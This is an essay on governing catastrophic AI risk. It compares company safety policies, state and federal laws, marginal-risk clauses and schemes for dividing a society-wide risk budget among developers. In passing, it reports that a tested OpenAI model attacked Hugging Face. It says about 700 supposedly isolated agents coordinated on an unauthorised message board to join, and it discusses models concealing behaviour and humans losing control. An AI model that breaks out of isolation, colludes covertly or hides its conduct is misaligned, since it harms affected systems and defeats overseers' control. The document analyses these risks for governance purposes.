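| California's SB 53 | In force | One developer, and one incident |
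| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | One developer, and one incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | One developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | One company |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | One model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | One company, and the pace of AI progress |

### The three companies' policies

Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering total risk. In regular Risk Reports, the company assesses all its public models, along with any internal models that add significant new risks. For each type of catastrophe, it analyses the risk that remains after its protections. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.

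Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports in February 2026 and described them as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the headings on AI systems with harmful goals in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which can't be added up across companies. If "low" means a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, ten companies at that level create a total risk of 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1 in 100, the total is nearly 10%.

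OpenAI rates each model's abilities in several areas, and the top two levels are High and Critical. It defines a Critical ability in cybersecurity partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, and the rating triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. The definition covers what one model can do, regardless of how many people use it or how many similar models exist.

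A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly omit how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI may fix this, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

Google DeepMind also tests each model against a list of "critical capability levels". In September it added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies both kinds of level to a single model. A company with ten models just below a critical level therefore complies as fully as a company with one.

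#### When the company crosses a threshold and its models do not

The choice of unit caused a practical difficulty at Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic considers its threshold for the automation of AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains.

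*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing to investors, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company.

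Anthropic's policy, however, ties some duties to individual models. The company must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether this duty applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has.

METR, an independent evaluator, had already examined the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two informed parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, they would find it even harder to agree on a numerical estimate of its risk.

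### Laws, the accord and the bills

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a company assesses the "systemic" risks of each of its most advanced models. It defines its own tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may express its estimates in words instead of numbers. The code therefore requires each company to set its own limit.

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe but doesn't limit how often one may occur. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model contributed to ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people, none would reach the threshold, despite 400 deaths in total. Large developers must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and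 report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit this law and the EU code.

New York's law is similar. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, a first among the states according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can show that one developer is careless, but not that the total risk is unacceptable because there are too many developers, even if each is careful.

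The White House accord of September 2026 also applies to each company separately. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the FAA approves aircraft one type at a time. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could restrain the whole industry, but they would control how fast danger increases without capping its level.

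### How a marginal-risk clause works

Some company policies do take other developers into account, through the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. A company that relies on it reasons as follows:

1. It estimates the risk from the AI systems that are already available. This is the baseline.
2. It estimates what the risk would be if it also released its new model.
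3. It subtracts the first figure from the second.
4. If the difference is small, it releases the model, which becomes part of the baseline for the next decision.

Suppose existing systems create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a new model would raise this to 1.05 in 1,000. The model's marginal risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, or 5% of the baseline.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed. It must also judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

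Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 50%. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to 60%. Only the judgement about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself, without a numerical standard. OpenAI must remain stricter than the laxest developer, so the minimum depends on how lax that developer chooses to be.

Anthropic's clause mainly requires disclosure and approval. If the company finds that industry-wide AI risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide, but if marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the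 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have created.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

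#### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also promised to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

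Neither promise applies if several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. This is probably the most dangerous situation, because it combines competition with weak protections. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but it does not commit to doing so.

### How small additions raise the total

If each release adds the same fraction a to the risk at that time, then

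total risk after n releases = original baseline × (1 + a)ⁿ

If a is 5% and n is 20, the total is 1.05²⁰ = 2.65 times the original baseline, so a yearly risk that began at 1 in 1,000 would grow to about 1 in 380. Every release would have passed a test that permitted a 5% increase. If each release had instead added 5% of the original baseline, the total would have doubled. The rest of the increase comes from measuring each addition against a baseline that has already grown.

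| Risk added by each release | Total after 20 releases, compared with the start | Releases needed to double the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 70 |
| 5% | 2.65 times | 15 |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 8 |

Stricter tests delay the increase but do not stop it. The formula assumes that every release adds risk and that nothing reduces it between releases. Withdrawing old models or improving defences, such as through faster vaccine development or software repairs, could offset the added risk. But a marginal test does not require anyone to check whether this has happened.

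A second problem arises even when the number of models is fixed. Suppose two companies have similar models, and the yearly risk would be zero with neither model, 1 in 1,000 with either one alone, and 1.1 in 1,000 with both. Each company can correctly calculate that its model adds only 0.1 in 1,000 to the risk from the other's. These two marginal risks sum to 0.2 in 1,000, so neither company counts the remaining 0.9 in 1,000, which is over four fifths of the risk the two models create together.

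A fixed baseline avoids the first problem. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would have to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Later models therefore do not make the test easier to pass. California's law excludes the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but it similarly does not count another AI model of this general kind as a source.

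Measured against a fixed baseline, the twentieth model in the example would show an increase of about 165% instead of 5%. A regulator who allowed a total increase of only 5% would have to allow no more releases after the first, or divide the 5% among all the developers.

### Arguments for and against marginal tests

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It gave up this commitment because the risk to society depends on every developer. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

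The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people a year want help making a weapon, and one company's unprotected model helps all of them. A second unprotected model would mostly help the same people, so keeping it off the market would save few lives. This resembles the case for allowing more reactors when each replaces a coal plant.

The argument that a model adds little risk when rivals offer similar ones is much weaker for accidents. If two companies' AI agents each have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a disaster while acting on their own, the total chance is about 1 in 50, because one company's accident does not make the other's less likely. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The existence of rival models did not reduce that harm, and a test that companies apply only before a release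 would have missed it.

Tests of marginal risk require more precision than anyone has. Even engineers' estimates of the meltdown rate at American reactors differed by a factor of six. A company cannot plausibly distinguish a 5% increase in the chance of an AI catastrophe from no increase. It also has a commercial incentive to resolve the doubt in its own favour. That incentive is a good reason for Anthropic's extra approvals and for outside review.

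Each company may wrongly treat the others' risks as unavoidable when they are partly a response to its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that a company will not fulfil. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the new policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On that view, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to. But a competitor who believed the old promise had less reason to race, and the new wording removes that reassurance.

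### How many models and developers there are

Growth in total risk depends on the number of releases, and estimates of that number depend on which models are counted. Most researchers count models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it projected about ten models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

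Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time, they expected a steady 14 to 16 new ones a year.

The number of models above a fixed threshold therefore grows quickly, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. The first number is more useful for estimating total risk, because older models can still cause harm after better ones appear. But even a steady 15 releases a year would roughly double total risk every year if each release raised it by 5%.

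The number of developers is smaller and also uncertain. The six companies in the White House accord are all American, so the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, or the risk they add.

#### Why training compute is a poor way to count

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still be above 10²⁶ operations.

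A count of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss most of the year's Claude models. SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside the law's definition.

The threshold becomes less accurate over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. In an example in its policy, Anthropic supposes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. After three years, it would take less than 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

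Counts of public models also leave out models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's charts show three such models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

Even a complete list of models would be a poor measure of exposure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a regulator could count them as one or two. A list would also count a model with a thousand users the same as one with a hundred million, whereas reactor-years and flight hours at least measure how long the hazard operated.

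Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use pretraining loss to help pace frontier AI development. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Each company would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. The limits also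 would not restrict how many models may operate below them.

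## Frontier AI: ways to divide a risk budget among models and developers

No current rule for frontier AI limits the total risk from all models and developers. Several people have proposed numbers for AI risk, or methods for choosing them, but nobody appears to have published a rule for dividing a society-wide limit among models or developers. The allocations and numbers in the worked examples are therefore illustrations.

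### Published numbers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that a company set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, before it decides whether to train or release a model. The company would use it mainly to work out which dangerous abilities should trigger stronger protections. They don't propose a numerical threshold for AI.

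However a risk budget is divided, a limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. The FAA once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each of 30 expected casualties per million launches. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million, the same figure that applies to each satellite's re-entry. The three old limits add up to 90, so the permitted total hardly changed.

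*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, and compares it to a budget. But it describes how a single developer would divide that budget among AI abilities such as coding. In one hypothetical example, a developer whose model reaches a certain score on a hacking test must meet a security standard that keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If six developers each ran a 1% risk, the chance of at least one such loss would be almost 6% a year. *CENTRY* (2026) also divides a budget inside one organisation, among the data, hardware and models of its AI system.

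The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a worldwide limit on extinction risk. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His meltdown figure is much stricter than the NRC's trial goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It is also a rate for one reactor, whereas extinction can happen only once for everybody. His conclusion is still sensible without the nuclear comparison. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction means 80 expected deaths a year, and 1 in a billion means eight.

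Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would mean several budgets instead of one.

Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT have defined a quantity to measure, without proposing a limit on it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the chance that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI the Compton constant. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because he put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The constant covers one attempt to control such a system. If developers make attempts at regular intervals and any failure is permanent, then

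chance of still having control = (1 − p)^(t ÷ τ)

where p is the Compton constant, t is the time elapsed and τ is the interval between attempts. With p at 1 in 1,000 and one attempt a month, the chance of still having control falls to half after 58 years. If six developers each make one attempt a month, it takes less than ten. In simplified games where a weaker AI supervised a much stronger one, supervision succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time. The games are too artificial to give a real value of p, and the researchers call their work a small first step.

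The most prominent proposals of 2026 are about the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A slower pace would give companies more time to find flaws, but none of the five principles sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

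| Proposal | Number | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | None for AI | One company's decisions to train or release a model |
| Campos and colleagues | 1% a year for $500 million in damage (an invented example) | One developer |
| *CENTRY* | Left to the organisation | One organisation's AI system |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, for extinction | The world |
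| Engels and colleagues | A probability to measure, with no limit | One attempt to control one system |
| Amodei | No probability | Each company, and the industry's pace |

### Six ways to divide 1 in 10,000

Suppose governments agree to limit the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere in the world to 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is 100 expected deaths a year. If it would kill everyone, it is 800,000, and every person on Earth has a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying in it, which HSE considered the most a single industrial plant should impose on a neighbour. So 1 in 10,000 is much too loose for extinction, but any total can be divided the same way. With Russell's stricter limit, every share would be 100,000 times smaller.

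Suppose also that there are six developers with five models each. The probabilities are small enough to add.

#### By model

If a total risk budget of 1 in 10,000 is divided equally among 30 models, each model's share is 3.3 in a million. If six more developers enter with five models each, there are 60 models and each share halves to 1.7 in a million. The Dutch formula for industrial sites also reduces each site's share as the number of sites grows.

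The owner of a model already in use would have to improve its safeguards or withdraw it every time somebody else released a new model. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot do either. A developer could also get five shares of the budget by releasing one model as five specialised versions.

#### By developer

Each of the six developers gets 17 in a million and divides it as it likes, including among models that it uses only internally. A developer therefore gains nothing by splitting a model into versions, and it has a reason to retire an old model when it wants room for a new one. The methods of Campos and colleagues and of *CENTRY* would fit this approach because both divide a budget inside one organisation. With twelve developers, each gets 8.3 in a million.

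But a company could still get a second share by splitting in two, so a regulator would have to count companies with common owners as one. Equal shares also give a developer with a thousand users the same allowance as one with hundreds of millions.

#### By use

A regulator could instead give out shares in proportion to how much people use each model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, contains a possible measure:

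score = C × A × R

where C is the computation that went into training the model, A is how independently it acts compared with the most autonomous system so far, and R is how widely it reaches compared with the most widely deployed one. A and R run from 0 to 1. Suppose two models took the same computation to train. The first has an A of 0.9 and an R of 0.5, and the second has 0.3 and 0.1, so the first scores 15 times as high.

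Under the proposal, models with higher scores need stronger protections. If a regulator instead used the score to divide the risk budget, the first model could be allowed to pose 15 times as much risk as the second, and every developer would have a reason to make its models more autonomous and spread them further. That could be acceptable if the benefits grew in the same proportion, but someone would have to check whether they did.

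Because A and R are relative to the leader, the scores stay the same if every model becomes twice as autonomous. They can be used to divide a fixed total, but not to detect that the total has grown. The proposal sets a small minimum for R so that a capable model confined to a test environment doesn't count as harmless. That seems wise, since the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was undergoing tests and had not been released.

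#### By tradable permits

The regulator could issue 100 permits, each allowing a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and let developers trade them. Suppose two developers hold 15 permits each. The first runs a risk of 15 in a million and can reduce it for $10 million per 1 in a million. The second runs a risk of 20 in a million, and each reduction of 1 in a million would cost it $100 million. Without trade, the second must spend $500 million to remove its excess risk of 5 in a million. With trade, the first cuts its own risk by 5 in a million for $50 million and sells its five spare permits to the second for, say, $250 million. Both are better off, and their combined risk is 30 in a million, the total their permits allow.

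A permit system works for air pollution because a meter can measure the tonnes leaving a chimney, but developers can only estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If the first developer's real risk were ten times its estimate, the two developers' combined risk would be 120 in a million, while their permits would cover only 30 in a million.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a 2023 result that taxes are inadequate when developers' beliefs about risk differ. Permits probably have the same weakness, because a developer that believes its models are harmless will sell its permits. The most overconfident developer could then hold the fewest permits while creating the most risk. To prevent this, the regulator would have to estimate the models' risk itself.

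#### By order of arrival

If a budget of 100 in a million were given out first come, first served, the first three developers might each claim 30. The fourth would get the remaining 10, and the last two would get nothing. Shares never shrink under this rule, so nobody has to modify a model after release. But it rewards companies for releasing early, when they know least about their models, and it would turn away a newcomer with a much safer model. Powers and Sieber objected to site-wide limits for reactors for a similar reason. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting every share expire after a year or two.

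#### With a reserve

Lundberg wanted aviation authorities to reserve part of the permitted accident rate for unforeseen causes. If governments reserved half of the AI budget, each of the 30 models would start with 1.7 in a million. Six new developers could take up the reserve without reducing anyone's share. If they never arrived, the reserve would cover unforeseen dangers.

Similarly, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources combined, excluding natural radiation and medical treatment. It also recommends a lower ceiling for each source, called a dose constraint, of about 0.3 millisieverts a year. Someone who lives near three sources that each reach the constraint receives 0.9 millisieverts, still within the limit. Operators must also reduce doses below the constraint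 where they reasonably can.

Radiation regulators need to know how many sources can reach the same person, not how many a country will eventually have, and distance keeps the number within reach small. Distance gives no such protection from AI because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies sell their services globally, so the harm could occur anywhere. If each of 30 models could use 30% of the AI budget, the total could reach nine times the limit. With that many models, the constraint on each would have to be a few percent of the budget at most. Radiation regulators also have the advantage that inspectors can measure doses after the fact and notice if the constraints are failing.

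| Rule | Share with six developers | What happens when six more arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By model | 3.3 in a million per model | Every share halves | Developers gain by splitting models |
| By developer | 17 in a million per developer | Every share halves | Ignores size and benefit |
| By use | 50 in a million for a developer with half of all use | Depends on how much people use the new models | Rewards growth |
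| Permits | Whatever each developer buys | Permits become more expensive | Needs reliable estimates |
| Order of arrival | 30 in a million for each of the first three | The newcomers get nothing | Rewards haste |
| By model, with half in reserve | 1.7 in a million per model | Shares stay the same, and the reserve is used up | Smaller shares at the start |

Allocating the budget by developer, with a reserve, looks the most workable of these options. It lets each developer decide how to use its share, removes the incentive to split models, and leaves room for new developers. The regulator would still have to know how much risk each developer was creating.

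### Careless developers and shared causes

Suppose five developers each run a yearly risk of 1 in a million and a sixth runs 1 in 1,000. The total is just over 1 in 1,000, about ten times the budget of 1 in 10,000, and the sixth developer accounts for 99.5% of it. If the other five halved their risks, the total would fall by 0.25%. An allocation rule therefore does little to reduce total risk unless somebody can identify the riskiest developer and make it lower its risk.

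Even the possibility of such a developer uses up much of the budget. Suppose all six report a risk of 1 in a million, but the regulator thinks each has a 1% chance of actually running a risk of 1 in 1,000. The expected total is then 66 in a million, two thirds of the budget, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of undetected carelessness. If the regulator's doubt about each is 5%, the expected total is three times the budget. Better inspection could reduce this total more than better safeguards at the careful companies could. This is a good argument for the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

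#### When several developers fail together

If six developers each have a 17 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 1 in 10,000. If a single shared flaw causes all the danger, that chance is only 17 in a million, but all six developers' models would fail at once. A shared flaw is better than independent risks when the catastrophe is extinction, which can happen only once, but it may be much worse when people could recover from the disaster. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If every developer's models have the same flaw, none of them can be trusted for defence.

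Developers use similar training methods, so their models seem likely to share flaws. Amodei reports that less severe incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The estimates can also share a flaw. Suppose all six developers rely on the same kind of safety test, and there is a 1% chance that this test misses a serious fault common to all their models. If it does, each developer would have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, although its test results would still put it within its share of the budget. That possibility alone adds about 6 in 10,000 to the total yearly risk, which is six times the budget, so a reserve of half the budget would not cover it.

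#### Copies of one model

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and their behaviour is far from independent. The Hugging Face attack involved a group of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that they had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1 in 100 chance of joining, about 12 would have done so. Agents with the same training and a way to communicate can persuade one another, so 700 acting together may be much more than 700 times as dangerous as one. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

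#### When one release changes another developer's risk

A developer may also raise the risk at other companies. Suppose one developer releases a strong model early, and a rival shortens its safety tests to keep up, which raises the rival's risk from 10 to 30 in a million. The first developer is still within its own share, but its release has added 20 in a million to the total. If the regulator counts the increase only against the rival's share, which seems fair since the rival chose to shorten the tests, the first developer has no reason to consider the pressure it creates.

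According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected models in their baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Giving each company a fixed share of the risk budget avoids this, since the share does not grow when a competitor becomes more dangerous.

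Releasing a model can also reduce risk, for example when the model finds and repairs security flaws. A regulator could give the developer credit for this, as some pollution schemes do for planting trees. Developers could easily exaggerate their credits, so it would be safer to count such benefits when setting the next year's total risk budget than to let a developer use them to offset its own risk.

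### A century of small risks

A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 accumulates to 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%, over a century and 9.5% over a thousand years. Because the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe keeps falling even when each year's budget looks small, Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still having control is one half. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it is about 6,900 years.

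If most of the danger comes while AI is new, a limit on total risk over that period makes more sense than a yearly one. A total of 1% spread evenly over ten years is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the yearly budget in the examples. General Atomic's engineers similarly sorted reactor accidents by their chance over the whole national programme. But nobody knows when the dangerous period will end, and a company that wants to take a large risk now can always say that later years will be safer.

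Airlines became safer by studying crashes, and reactor operators learned from Three Mile Island. An irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, would leave no chance to correct the mistakes that caused it. Until one happens, the count stays at zero whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Regulators would have to rely on smaller incidents and on tests.

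### Growth in agent use

The closest AI equivalent of aviation's flight hour is the agent-hour, one AI agent working for one hour. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models, or about 1.9 billion based on a cheaper one. A hundred million agents running nonstop would work 876 billion hours a year, nearly 9,000 times as many as the world's airliners fly.

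At one catastrophe per billion agent-hours, the figure that aircraft designers use for a single failure condition, these agents would cause 876 catastrophes a year. To keep the total risk within 1 in 10,000 a year, they would need a rate of about 1 in 9 quadrillion per agent-hour, which no test could confirm directly.

The growth is as much of a problem as the size. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026 how fast the capacity to run agents is rising. If agents used all of that capacity and the risk per agent-hour stayed constant, the total risk would also rise 4.6 times in a year. The table starts from a total that exactly meets the budget.

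| Years of growth at 4.6 times a year | Agent-hours compared with the start | Yearly risk if the rate per agent-hour stays constant | Rate that keeps the total at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | The starting rate |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1 in 2,200 | 22% of it |
| 2 | 21 | 1 in 470 | 4.7% of it |
| 3 | 97 | 1 in 100 | 1% of it |

The risk per agent-hour would have to fall by 78% a year to keep total risk constant. For a fleet of reactors that doubled every ten years, the risk per reactor would have to fall by only 7% a year. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow, but even annual doubling would require the risk per agent-hour to halve every year.

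Developers would probably use the capacity. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling about every month. That pace can't continue for long, because a year of it would mean a 4,096-fold increase.

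European air traffic planners set a rate per flight hour by dividing a tolerable yearly total by forecast traffic 15 years ahead. The same method could work for AI only with very frequent updates. AI chip capacity, measured by raw computation, grew 2.6 times over the same year. If a regulator had used that figure to forecast agent use, the resulting limit would have allowed 1.8 times the budget after one year and 3.1 times after two.

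Assuming a constant risk per agent-hour is reasonable for mistakes that individual agents make, such as deleting the wrong database. The assumption is much less suitable for terrorism, where the number of people who want to attack limits the risk, or for loss of control, where the model's abilities may matter more than the number of agent-hours.

There is some evidence that ordinary harm has not kept pace with use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring, but the polls cover only three months, leave out attacks on companies, and provide little evidence about rare disasters.

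### Objections to an AI risk budget

#### Nobody can estimate the risks

Koessler and colleagues consider this the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to count, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. Leaders in the field disagree widely about the risk. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the danger negligible.

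With disagreement on this scale, a regulator could not use 3.3 in a million as a pass or fail test. Campos and colleagues reply that developers already accept some level of risk whenever they choose their safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is. Outsiders could check and criticise a stated number. Koessler and colleagues add that committing to a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

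They suggest using the risk limit to set limits on things people can test. Analysts would trace the steps by which a model could cause harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. The company would then test for those abilities. In the scheme of Campos and colleagues, each tested ability has a required level of protection, and a developer that can't provide it must stop development until it can.

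Companies also have an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different person assess each step toward harm. For a biological weapon, the steps might be coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Splitting the work this way makes it harder for one optimistic person to produce a low overall estimate. But errors multiply across the steps, so if all five assessors guess half the true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

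Counting smaller incidents is probably the best check available. If agents got around a restriction once in 10 million agent-hours, a hundred million agents running nonstop would do so about 240 times a day, and a developer could notice within days that the rate had changed. European air traffic providers used fixed ratios to connect small incidents with accidents, and an AI regulator could do the same. The ratio would be much less certain for AI, since models that conceal their behaviour might cause few visible incidents before a large one.

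#### A budget leaves out the benefits

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, a limit that delayed progress by a year could lead to millions of deaths. But a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, before counting future generations. Whether the budget is too strict therefore depends on how much of the benefit requires the risky models, and how much could come from existing models or slightly slower progress.

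Koessler and colleagues would set a higher risk limit where the benefits are larger. They describe how maritime regulators did this. The regulators took aviation as an example of a safe industry and calculated its ratio of benefits to deaths, using airlines' revenue to estimate the benefits. They then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than the company earns from it.

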